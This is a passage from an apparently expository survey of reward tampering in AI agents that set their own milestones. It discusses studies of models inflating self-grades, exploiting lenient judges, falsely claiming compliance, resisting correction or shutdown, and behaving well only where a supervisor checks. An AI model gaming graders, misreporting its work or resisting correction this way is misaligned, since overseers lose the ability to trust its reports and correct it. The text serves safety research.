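On summaries, Llama's reward in Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In Control, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. In Selfgrade, grade inflation was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. Grades were inflated in arithmetic too, but Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right, which is consistent with the point that inflated grades and good answers can occur together.

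In the Honest condition, where grades earned no reward, the model still inflated its grades for summaries by about 0.55, though inflation was near zero or negative for the other tasks. Nothing rewarded accuracy, so training did not directly push the model to correct its grades. The 0.55 may also overstate the model's overconfidence, because a good one-sentence summary can share few words with the reference. If such a summary scores 0.2 and the model grades it 0.7 for quality, the model looks overconfident by 0.5.

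Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make manipulation more attractive because the model expects less from honest work. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, which is that inflation cannot exceed 1 minus the accuracy. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can inflate its grades by at most 0.20. The experiment still shows that small models learn to inflate within a few hundred rounds when grades are the reward. However, it covers only two models, and they only have to give a single number to manipulate their reward.

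### Lenient grading makes milestones look ambitious

Suppose the coding agent in the bug-fix example itself declares whether it has reached its milestone. It then receives $\lambda$ every time for "write a test that reproduces the bug", just as it does for "open the file". The expected return is $0.5 + \lambda$ with the test milestone and $0.3 + \lambda$ with the file milestone, so the agent prefers the more demanding one at every $\lambda$.

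More generally, let $f$ be the probability that the grader accepts the demanding milestone when the agent has not reached it. The agent writes a working test with probability 0.6, so it collects the reward with probability $0.6 + 0.4f$. The value of $\lambda$ above which the easy milestone wins is then

$$\lambda^* = \frac{0.2}{0.4(1-f)} = \frac{0.5}{1-f}.$$

| False claims accepted ($f$) | Return from the demanding milestone | Easy milestone wins above | Share of rewarded tests that do not work |
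|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.5 + 0.6\lambda$ | 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.5 | $0.5 + 0.8\lambda$ | 1 | 25% |
| 0.75 | $0.5 + 0.9\lambda$ | 2 | 33% |
| 1 | $0.5 + \lambda$ | never | 40% |

A lenient grader therefore makes the agent's choice of milestones look better. At $f = 1$, a designer who reads the log sees only demanding milestones, all marked as reached, although 40% of the tests do not work. The agent still tries to write the test because the test helps with the repair, but it need not attempt a milestone that doesn't help. It could set the milestone "prove that the whole program is free of bugs" and mark it as reached without trying. Ambitious milestones are therefore evidence of progress only if someone other than the agent decides which ones it has reached.

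Easy definitions and lenient grading are substitutes, since either one secures the full milestone reward. Lean grades Bourbaki's lemmas strictly, but the agent can still choose trivial ones. If the designer fixes demanding milestones but lets the agent grade them, the agent can falsely claim to have met them. The table also shows that perfect grading does not solve the original problem, because it brings the threshold back to 0.5, where the agent again has a reason to open the file and stop there.

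Agreement between a model's definitions and its own verdicts is also weak evidence that the verdicts are correct. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes a model that wrote its own test cases for a grading checklist and agreed with itself on 71 or 72 of 72, while the checklist failed 94% of correct reports. The model had checked its standard only against its own judgment. Reward-seeking does not explain the error, because the model was too strict.

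### Frozen graders and persuasive transcripts

When the agent and the reward function use the same observations, the agent has some reason to keep them accurate, because it needs them for its own decisions. Everitt and colleagues note that this reason disappears when the two receive different observations. This is the case when the agent writes a summary for its grader, since a false summary doesn't take any information away from the agent.

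In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems against frozen judges. Each judge saw the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer, and decided whether the solution was right. Wang logged how many answers the judge accepted for 11 pairings of model and judge, and the number rose after training in all 11. Accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 0.04 in any of the 12 pairings tested.

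The setup closest to self-grading paired a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a judge of the same size and family. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 78% to 99%, while the model's accuracy fell from 61% to 43%. When Wang rewarded the same model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points, so the training method could improve accuracy. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the acceptance rate rose from 66% to 78% and the model's accuracy stayed at 61%.

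In Wang's example of an accepted wrong answer, the model correctly works out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then makes what looks like an ordinary mistake and adds these up to 31 instead of 41. This is gaming, because the wrong sum is openly written out and exploits a judge that checks badly. If a transcript instead reports a successful test run that never took place, the record no longer matches what happened, which is input tampering.

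A frozen copy of the agent can be a useful grader if it has information that the agent lacks. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned to write research plans while a copy from before training graded them. Only the grader saw the grading criteria, which other models had extracted from published papers. Machine learning experts compared plans for 100 research goals and preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their judgments.

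Even so, the copy became less reliable as training went on. The scores it gave kept rising, but after about 120 steps they diverged from those of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, which had helped to select the training examples but did not supply the reward. The copy also rated the plans as getting cheaper to carry out, while the stronger model rated them as getting more expensive. On the related question of feasibility, the human experts agreed with the stronger model, and judged the trained model's plan the more feasible one only 36% of the time. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100, which they could choose only because they had an outside grader to compare with.

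### External checks

The most direct remedy is a check whose result the agent cannot write. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) compared judges that only read a response with a judge that can also run programs, for example to count words. They trained the same model against each judge and tested it on instructions that a program can verify.

When trained against one of the judges that only read responses, the model learned to claim that it had followed the instructions. It did so explicitly in 56 of 541 responses, up from 1 before training, while the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. When trained against the judge that runs programs, it made such a claim in at most 2 responses, and the share rose to 76.0%. A claim of compliance cannot change the number a program returns, but the judge's ability to count explains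 only part of the difference, because training against another reading-only judge led to one such claim and a share of 75.0%.

Other researchers report the same behaviour. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed to satisfy the grading criteria even where the requested derivation was missing. To measure how much such claims affected the scores, the researchers regraded the responses with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each content criterion it credited. A designer could also use such a judge to supply the reward, which should help against bare claims, but the agent also writes the text that the judge quotes. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on models that predict how an environment will respond, reports that a model can raise its score by inserting praise for its own output. In that paper, a rule-based program supplies part of the reward, and praise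 in a passage with one correct answer earns nothing.

An external check works only if the agent cannot control what the checker reads and the check captures the milestone. In the bug-fix example, a program could run the agent's test on the original code and give a reward of $\lambda$ if the test fails. But a test that always fails would also earn the reward, so the program would also have to confirm that the test passes on correctly repaired code. This is possible in training if the designer already has a repair. Many milestones, such as "understand why the crash occurs", have no such check.

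### A live grader with fixed criteria

*Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that grades itself with its current weights but does not set the criteria. The criteria come from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations for which physicians wrote lists of criteria, each worth some number of points. The model, Qwen3-32B, answered a question without seeing the list, then read the list and judged its answer on each criterion separately. Its reward was the number of points it gave itself divided by the maximum.

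Ye and colleagues trained on 4,000 easier conversations and tested on 1,000 hard ones, with GPT-4.1 as an independent grader. Training with a frozen grader raised the score from 0.147 to 0.446, and training with the live grader raised it to between 0.486 and 0.500. The live version also needed half as many processors, since it didn't run a separate grader during training.

Self-grading did not lead to the collapse that Africa and Ting observed. This may be because the model could not give itself an overall grade. It had to answer about 11 specific questions about each response, based on criteria that it did not choose and could not see while writing the response. The model was also much larger than Africa and Ting's, so comparing the two experiments does not isolate the effect of the criteria.

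Because the grader's weights change, a rising reward may mean better answers or a more lenient grader, so Ye and colleagues did not compare training rewards between the live and frozen versions. Instead, they compared the grader's verdicts with physicians' and found that agreement did not decline. This is reassuring, but a grader could keep agreeing with physicians about familiar answers while becoming lenient towards the new kinds of answers that training produces. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a model and a grader that adapt to each other without outside evidence can settle on shared shortcuts. The physicians' criteria provided some of that evidence in this experiment.

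### Better grading leaves incomplete criteria exploitable

HealthBench scores don't show whether the answers improved in ways the criteria omit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated this question from grading errors in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model on medical and scientific questions using either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then judged the results.

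They looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly begun to credit and measured how often all three panel members rejected the credit. With the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. Both graders made similar kinds of mistakes, most often crediting a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them. A self-set milestone such as "find the cause and write a test for it" can be wrongly credited in the same way.

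The panel then compared the medical model trained against the strong grader with the untrained model. When the panel used the criteria, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When it judged overall quality without them, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues point to the criteria as a likely cause. About 90% of the criteria's weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it can go wrong. The evidence is correlational, the researchers trained only one model per configuration, and the panel consisted of language models. But even a more accurate grader cannot penalize faults that the criteria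 leave out.

This also qualifies Ye and colleagues' result, because about three quarters of the weight in HealthBench is for including something in the response. Their trained model improved most in completeness and context awareness, but its communication got worse. An agent that writes its own milestones has even more freedom, because it decides what the criteria leave out.

### Rewarding the whole history

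Everitt and colleagues analyse two further remedies for input tampering. One is a history-based reward, which depends on every action and observation so far:

$$R_t = R(O_1, A_1, \dots, O_t, A_t; \Theta_t).$$

They show that if a deterministic policy can reliably do the task, some reward function of this kind avoids the problem. The function rewards the agent as long as it has done exactly what that policy would do. In the gridworld with fake diamonds, it would reward an agent that takes one step up and one step to the right, and then stops. An agent that detoured to the square that adds fake diamonds would stop receiving reward.

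Taken literally, this is useless, because a designer who knew the right policy could program it directly. The practical version is a grader that examines how the agent reached its result. In the bug-fix example, it would check the command log for the test run instead of relying on the agent's closing summary. The log must come from a system the agent cannot edit, and it must contain enough information to tell success from failure.

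A history-based reward does not protect the reward function itself. Once an agent has replaced the function, the old one can no longer penalize the change. With a live grader, every training update replaces the function, so the next version of the model may grade less strictly even if the log is complete.

### Rewarding what the agent believes

The other remedy bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed it in response to the "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent choose its own observations. His agent first learns a model $q$ of its environment. It then values a history $h$ of actions and observations by

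$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z),$$

where $z$ ranges over the possible courses of hidden events. The agent averages over what may really have happened, given everything it has seen and done.

Hibbard's main example has three switches that follow a nearly regular cycle, with a 1% chance of an irregularity at each step. The agent sees two of them and gets a reward of 1 when it correctly guesses the third. It can also use a delusion box to set what it sees, but this would keep it from tracking the irregularities and make its guesses worse. Its model predicts this, so the agent doesn't use the box.

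The same reasoning applies to a milestone. Suppose the coding agent's reward is $\lambda$ times the probability it assigns to its test reproducing the bug. It could print a fake crash message, but it would know the message was fake, so its probability would not rise. This differs from the Selfgrade condition, although both seem to reward the agent for its opinion. The agent can set its grade to 1 without changing the beliefs it uses to predict and plan, but if it made one of those beliefs false, it would plan badly.

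Hibbard shows that the remedy works in examples but does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents. He notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so the need to observe gives it no reason to avoid the box. Everitt and colleagues add that observations must sometimes reveal whether the agent is making progress, and that the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent can game the reward function by entering states that the function misinterprets. The need to interpret beliefs correctly is a serious obstacle for language models, which do not store their beliefs in a labelled list.

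Learning can also change how an agent's predictive model encodes the same belief. One version might encode 90% confidence in success as $(0.9, 0.1)$, and a later version as $(0.1, 0.9)$. A fixed reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. An agent that foresees this may try to keep its old predictive model. Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions. They show that, under these assumptions, an agent has no incentive to influence the predictive model if it plans as though its later actions will still follow the current one.

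## Judging a milestone choice by the reward function already in force

An agent can gain reward by setting an easy milestone because the milestone becomes part of the reward function that scores later events. If the agent instead evaluates future events with the reward function it had before setting the milestone, reaching "open the file" adds nothing to the total, because the earlier function does not include that milestone. The idea of evaluating future events this way is older than the formal study of reward tampering. Whether it removes the incentive to set easy milestones depends on what the earlier function contains.

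### Self-rewriting programs

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function. One routine acts in the world while another searches for a proof that a particular rewrite gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds one, the program carries out the rewrite. Leaving the code alone includes continuing the search, so a rewrite must also have higher expected utility than waiting for a better one.

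Schmidhuber argues that such a machine could not switch to a bogus utility function that promises large rewards soon, because it would first have to prove the switch useful according to its present utility function. But his standard example of a utility function is the expected sum of the reward signals the machine receives. A machine with that function can seek high signals from any source without rewriting anything. He accepts that in some environments it would do best to delete most of its software and repeat one rewarding action forever.

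Hibbard proved a related result for an agent that chooses, along with each action, the policy it will follow next. He assumed a constant discount factor, an environment that cannot read or change the agent's program, and an agent that changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Under these assumptions, the agent never changes its policy, and so never changes its utility function. If another policy ties with the current one, the agent keeps the current one. An agent that must write a milestone may face many ties, and it cannot always settle them by doing nothing.

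### Today's parameters for every future state

Everitt and colleagues call the principle current-reward-function optimization. At step $k$ of an episode with $m$ steps, a standard agent maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t),$$

whereas a current-reward-function agent maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

The two agents differ only in the index on $\Theta$. If $\Theta$ is a settings file, the standard agent scores each future state with the settings that will be in the file at that time. The current-reward-function agent copies today's settings and scores every future state with the copy. It cannot influence today's settings, because they were in place before it acted.

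The agent makes a new copy of the reward function at every step, so its preferences can change when the file changes. In the rocks and diamonds example, it might push rocks into the goal area and then meet the user, who corrects its reward function. It would then push the rocks out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call such behaviour time-inconsistent and distinguish two kinds of agent by how each plans for it.

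A TI-considering agent predicts that its later actions will follow whatever reward function is in force at the time. To plan, it works backwards from the last step and finds the best action for every combination of state and reward function. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will follow today's reward function to the end, even though its later actions will follow the later functions. Its planning is simpler because it does not need to predict the reward function.

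In the version of rocks and diamonds that starts with a faulty reward for rocks, the TI-considering agent avoids both the user and the squares that change the parameters, and gathers rocks. The TI-ignoring agent walks over the user's square, receives the correction and gathers diamonds. It crosses that square without seeking the correction, because the square is next to its starting point, on the direct way to the objects, and the agent has no reason to go around.

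### The realistic and ignorant agents of 2016

These agents have predecessors in the work of Everitt, Filan and colleagues on agents that can modify themselves. The "realistic" agent is the TI-considering agent under an older name, and the "ignorant" agent makes the same assumption about its later actions as the TI-ignoring agent. Each chooses its next policy $\pi_{t+1}$ along with its action in the world. With $h'$ for the history one step later, they value this choice by

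$$\text{ignorant: } \mathbb{E}\left[u_t(h') + \gamma V_t^{\pi}(h')\right] \qquad \text{realistic: } \mathbb{E}\left[u_t(h') + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\right].$$

The ignorant and realistic agents both use the current utility function $u_t$, while the hedonistic agent uses the next one. The ignorant agent assumes that its current policy $\pi$ will keep choosing its actions, while the realistic agent assumes that the policy it is about to adopt will choose them.

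The theorems about these agents assume modification independence, which means the agent's observations and utilities depend on its actions in the world and not on how it has modified itself.

The theorem for the ignorant agent is that replacing one self-modification with another does not change a policy's value, provided that the policies ignore past modifications. An optimal ignorant agent may therefore modify itself or not, and may turn itself into an agent that performs arbitrarily badly.

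If the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, then every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. The proof of this theorem goes step by step. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would respond badly to some observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so the bad response makes the new policy's expected value lower than that of keeping the original. An optimal agent therefore does not adopt the new policy.

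This improves on Hibbard's result because it holds however the agent breaks ties. The guarantee covers only situations the agent actually reaches. A realistic version of their chess player would not set its own utility to a constant 1, since a future self satisfied with any position would win fewer games. But the theorem does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

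### Three assumptions about the reward function

In the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues split modification independence into three assumptions, each of which removes arrows from the causal influence diagram:

- The reward function is private. It does not affect the state of the world directly, only through the agent's actions.
- It is uninformative. Once the agent knows the current state and action, the reward function tells it nothing more about the next state: $P(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t, \Theta_{1:t}) = P(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t)$.
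- It is state-based. When today's function scores a future step, the score depends on the state at that step and not on the reward function that will be in force then.

If all three hold, a TI-considering agent's only possible instrumental goal for its reward function is to preserve it. The relevant path is $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$, where the current reward function determines $R_3$. The agent cares about the next reward function only because that function will guide its next action.

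A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the reward function if the function is private and state-based. This holds even if the function is informative, because the agent plans as if it will never see a later reward function.

Preserving the reward function here means only that every policy that is optimal under the new function is also optimal under the current one. The two functions may otherwise differ.

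### When only the task reward is in force

Neither paper discusses milestones, but both apply if we treat the milestone as a reward parameter. Before the coding agent in the bug-fix example writes anything, its reward function contains only the task reward, because no milestone is in force. A TI-considering agent values each milestone at the chance that it will then repair the bug, which is 0.3 for "open the file" and 0.5 for "write a test that reproduces the bug". The agent does not count the milestone reward when it compares the two, so it chooses the demanding milestone at every $\lambda$.

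The size of $\lambda$ can still matter indirectly, because it affects the agent's later actions. If $\lambda$ were very large, the agent might later spend all its time perfecting the test and neglect the repair. A TI-considering agent would predict this and take it into account when valuing the milestone.

Once the agent has written the demanding milestone, its reward function is the task reward plus $\lambda$ for passing that test. Switching to "open the file" would earn nothing under this function and would make the agent less likely to pass the test. The agent therefore has no reason to replace a hard milestone with an easy one halfway through.

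A designer could make the same change to Bourbaki's reward formula. An agent choosing a new lemma at step $k$ would value future proof states by $R(s_t, g_k)$ instead of $R(s_t, g_t)$. It would then judge each lemma by the goals it already had, and a trivial lemma would bring no gain.

The agent's preference for demanding milestones depends on its later work being imperfect. If its later actions would already be optimal for the task, no milestone could improve them, and "the repository exists" would be as good as any other, because it preserves the reward function in the loose sense above. The agent might then write an easy milestone without being tempted by the reward. The figures of 0.3 and 0.5 exclude this case because they are based on the assumption that a good milestone improves later work.

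A TI-ignoring agent expects to continue under the task reward alone, whichever milestone it writes. If its chance of a repair without guidance is 0.3, it gives both milestones a value of 0.3, so it has no reason to prefer either the easy milestone or the demanding one.

### When the function pays for any milestone

Designers of milestone rewards usually fix the rule before the agent starts. The agent receives the task reward plus $\lambda$ for reaching whatever milestone is current. This rule is already in force when the agent writes its first milestone, so an agent that judges the future by today's reward function now judges it by this rule. The reward at each step depends on the milestone in force at that step, so the reward function is not state-based. The direct path from the milestone to the reward, $A_1 \to G_2 \to R_2$, returns even though the agent uses today's function throughout.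 The agent again chooses the easy milestone when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5.

Counting the milestone as part of the state would not help. The reward function would then be state-based, but it would also never change. There would be no time-inconsistency to consider or ignore, so both kinds of agent would behave like a standard agent.

| Agent | Reward function in force when it chooses | Value of easy milestone | Value of demanding milestone | Choice |
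|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-considering | Task reward only | 0.3 | 0.5 | Demanding |
| TI-ignoring | Task reward only | 0.3 | 0.3 | Indifferent |
| Either kind | Task reward plus $\lambda$ for any milestone reached | $0.3 + \lambda$ | $0.5 + 0.6\lambda$ | Easy if $\lambda > 0.5$ |

In a program, the difference is when the planner looks up the milestone. One planner copies the text of the current milestone at the moment of decision and scores all its plans with that copy. Another stores an instruction to read the milestone file at every future step. Their scores differ only for plans in which the agent writes a new milestone, which are the plans that matter here. A designer who writes "add $\lambda$ for the current milestone" into a reward script has chosen the second lookup, perhaps without noticing.

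### Plans that users read or edit

Even if the function is state-based, the other two assumptions can fail when the agent writes its milestones in a plan that people see.

An agent's choice of reward function can affect the world through the people who read it. A user who reads the milestone "write a test that reproduces the bug" may let the agent run for another hour, while one who reads "open the file" may stop it. Both kinds of agent may therefore choose a milestone for the impression it makes. Everitt and colleagues give the similar example of an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. An impressive milestone might help the repair by getting the agent more time, but the user could no longer rely on the plan to learn what the agent will do.

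A language model also reads its own milestone, which stays in the transcript it sees before each later action. The milestone therefore serves as a note as well as a reward parameter. A TI-ignoring agent ignores how a new reward function will affect its later work, but it could still consider how a note will affect that work. It would then have a reason to write a useful milestone, so the milestone's lack of privacy helps the designer in this case.

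The assumption that reward functions are uninformative fails if users edit milestones. Suppose the agent writes "test the crash on startup" and the user changes this to "test the crash on export". The agent can infer from the edit where the bug is likely to be. A TI-considering agent that foresees this may write a vague milestone to provoke a correction. If the correction would raise the chance of repair to 0.6, the vague milestone is worth more than the demanding one at 0.5. The agent gains information by taking up the user's time, which the task reward does not count. A TI-ignoring agent has no such motive, because it does not plan to learn from later reward functions.

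### Resistance to correction

Preserving the current reward function is only useful if the function is right. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a badly specified utility function. If the agent is supposed to refine its utility function as it learns, it will want to modify itself to stop learning. It may also switch off exploration, because trying actions that seem worse lowers its expected utility.

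A milestone can create the same conflict. Suppose the coding agent has committed itself to writing a test, and the user then realizes that reading the crash log would be quicker. If the user changes the milestone, the chance of a repair rises from 0.5 to 0.7, but the chance that the agent writes the test falls from 0.6 to 0.1. The agent's current function still pays $\lambda$ for the test, so its values are

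$$\text{no correction: } 0.5 + 0.6\lambda \qquad\qquad \text{correction: } 0.7 + 0.1\lambda.$$

A TI-considering agent prefers to accept the correction when $\lambda$ is below 0.4 and to avoid it when $\lambda$ is above 0.4, even though the correction would make the repair more likely. A weight large enough to make the agent work hard for a milestone may therefore also make it defend a bad one.

Shutdown is the extreme case. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an optimal agent resists immediate shutdown whenever continuing has strictly higher expected value. Shutdown is worth 0 in that model because no reward follows it, so an agent that expects any positive reward from a milestone it has nearly reached has a reason to resist.

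A broader objection to keeping an early reward function is that people's preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares several objectives for this situation. Optimizing the initial reward function is likely to lock it in, and the outcome can be arbitrarily bad by the standards people hold later. The agent may also still have incentives to influence those people, even though its objective ignores changes in their preferences.

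### The weakness of indifference

TI-ignoring agents avoid the problem of resistance, and researchers developed related techniques for this purpose. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes ways to make an agent act as if certain events could never happen, or as if it did not anticipate a change of reward function, so that it has no motive to prevent either.

The drawback is that the TI-ignoring agent has no motive to prevent harmful changes either. If someone offers it a tiny reward for accepting an arbitrary new reward function, it accepts, because it sees a gain and no loss. An agent resists both correction and sabotage when it forecasts that a new reward function would change its later behavior. The TI-ignoring agent doesn't make that forecast, so it resists neither. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two kinds of agent depends on whether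 it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

An agent can choose the wrong milestone even without a saboteur. Suppose the designer deducts 0.01 for the extra text of a demanding milestone, to keep plans short. A TI-ignoring agent values the easy milestone at 0.3 and the demanding one at 0.29, so it writes the easy one and gives up two repairs in every ten to avoid the 0.01 deduction. A TI-considering agent would value the demanding milestone at 0.49 and the easy one at 0.3, so it would write the demanding one. Indifference removes the incentive from the milestone reward, but then any other small incentive determines the choice.

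### Which learning algorithms behave like which agent

The agents so far are ideal planners, but most real agents learn their behaviour from experience. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied a closely related problem, in which the action an agent carries out may differ from the one its policy selects, for example because a supervisor overrides it. They asked which algorithms learn to avoid such overrides.

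The answer depends on how an algorithm estimates $Q(s, a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each algorithm moves its estimate towards the reward just received plus a discounted value for the next state:

- Q-learning uses $\max_{a'} Q(S', a')$, the value of the best next action, even if a supervisor would block that action.
- Virtual Sarsa uses the value of an action drawn from the agent's own policy, whether or not the agent gets to carry it out.
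- Empirical Sarsa uses the value of the action that the agent actually carries out, including any override.

Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best without overrides, provided they try every action in every state infinitely often. Empirical Sarsa does not always converge. When it does, it accounts for overrides at future steps but not at the present one. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward, account for all overrides.

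Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides even though it is on-policy, meaning that it learns about the policy it follows. This refutes an earlier hypothesis that only off-policy algorithms ignore overrides. Off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, learn about the best policy while following another.

The clearest experiment gives an agent a choice between acting in a simulation and acting in reality. Completing the task earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real attempt and the agent gets −3.

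The researchers also used two small gridworlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small immediate reward, after which many of its actions become random.

| Algorithm | Simulation or reality | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
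| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Would exploit | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes task | Exploits | Yes | No |

In the first experiment, each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept getting caught. Empirical Sarsa ended up with a reward of 1 in the simulation, where nobody checked it. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well only where the supervisor looks. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, since they make the flaw in the reward function obvious.

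The trade-off between the two kinds of current-reward-function agent also appears in the gridworlds. The algorithms that leave the off switch alone also drink the whisky, because they ignore both the supervisor's interference and the damage they do to themselves.

Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and some variants of Sarsa naturally TI-considering. The analogy is incomplete because an override changes a single action, while a new reward function changes the agent's whole later policy. This difference is noted in a summary of *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

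A more important gap for milestones is that the algorithm determines what an agent assumes about its later actions, but not which reward function it uses to value the results. A Q-learning agent that receives $\lambda$ for reaching easy milestones learns to write easy milestones, so designers still have to replace $\Theta_t$ with $\Theta_k$ themselves. Langlois and Everitt did not test GRPO, the method behind several of the language agents described earlier. GRPO is most similar to evolution strategies because it favours attempts that received a high total reward. If that total includes milestone reward, GRPO gives no protection against easy milestones.

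### A learner that checks its own updates

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built a learning agent that follows the principle. The agent keeps a model of its reward function and an estimate of long-run value. When a reward differs noticeably from the model's prediction, the agent makes two copies of itself before learning from the experience, and trains one copy with the experience and one without. It scores the behaviour of both copies with its current reward model and value estimate, and keeps the experience only if learning from it does not lower the score. Because the agent predicts how a change will affect its later behaviour, it is closer to a TI-considering agent than to a TI-ignoring one.

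In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for each rock from −1 to +10. An ordinary learner exploited the switch, but the checking agent did about as well at the intended task as a learner trained directly on the intended reward. The same was true in all seven test environments, three of which used simulated robots with faulty sensors or other false sources of reward.

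The agent has to make its comparison over many training steps. Comparing its behaviour before and after a single step proved unreliable, because by the time the behaviour changed, the value estimate had already come to favour the hack.

Much of the protection comes from what the agent learned beforehand. The researchers first trained it on experience without reward hacking, which for the gridworlds meant removing the switch or its equivalent. In the environment where they varied the amount of this training, an agent with none did no better than an ordinary learner. When they froze the pretrained reward model and dropped the check, the agent still matched the learner with the intended reward in five of the seven environments, but performance collapsed where the frozen model contained errors. On the robot tasks, the checks made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

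Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the agent's score for each copy is within $\varepsilon$ of the intended reward that the copy would earn, the agent rejects any experience that would lower the intended reward by more than $2\varepsilon$. In the bug-fix example, switching from the demanding milestone to the easy one lowers the chance of repair by 0.2, so an agent that had learned only the task reward, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, would reject an experience that led to this switch.

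If the agent's earlier training had included milestone rewards with $\lambda = 0.6$, it would score the easy milestone at 0.90 and the demanding one at 0.86, so it would accept the switch as an improvement. The true values are 0.3 and 0.5, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be at least 0.6, and the guarantee would cover only losses above 1.2, which cannot occur.

The researchers describe the same limit with CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. If the reward model has already learned that boosts are valuable, the check will not reject behaviour that exploits them. They also warn that a badly calibrated starting model can entrench bad preferences. An agent that has learned to value easy milestones might reject the experience that would correct it.

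## Milestones set by a process the agent cannot influence

An agent that judges the future by its present reward function either resists correction of that function's mistakes or lets anyone replace the function. A different approach lets the agent anticipate changes to its reward function but gives it no way to influence them. For milestones, this means using a process whose output does not depend on the agent's behaviour. A separate model with fixed weights is not enough, because the agent can still influence the model's output if it controls the input.

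### Rigging and influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while already trying to maximize it. A learning process $\rho$ assigns each reward function $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$, given the complete history $h_n$ of actions and observations. The agent tries to maximize its score under whichever function it learns, so it may try to learn one that is easy to score well on.

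Their running example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. The banker's reward function $R_B$ pays 10 and the doctor's, $R_D$, pays 1, because banking is the easier career to succeed in. What the child can do depends on what the parents would say:

- The parents agree, but the child does not know on what. Asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable.
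- Each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other. The child's choice of parent can change the answer but not the odds. The process is unriggable, yet the child can influence it.
- The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". It picks its own reward function by picking a parent, so the process is riggable.

Formally, a process is uninfluenceable if the environment $\mu$ alone determines the probabilities of the reward functions, through some distribution $\eta$:

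$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n).$$

The history then matters only as evidence about the environment. A process is unriggable if the expected reward function,

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R,$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$ after any partial history $h_m$.

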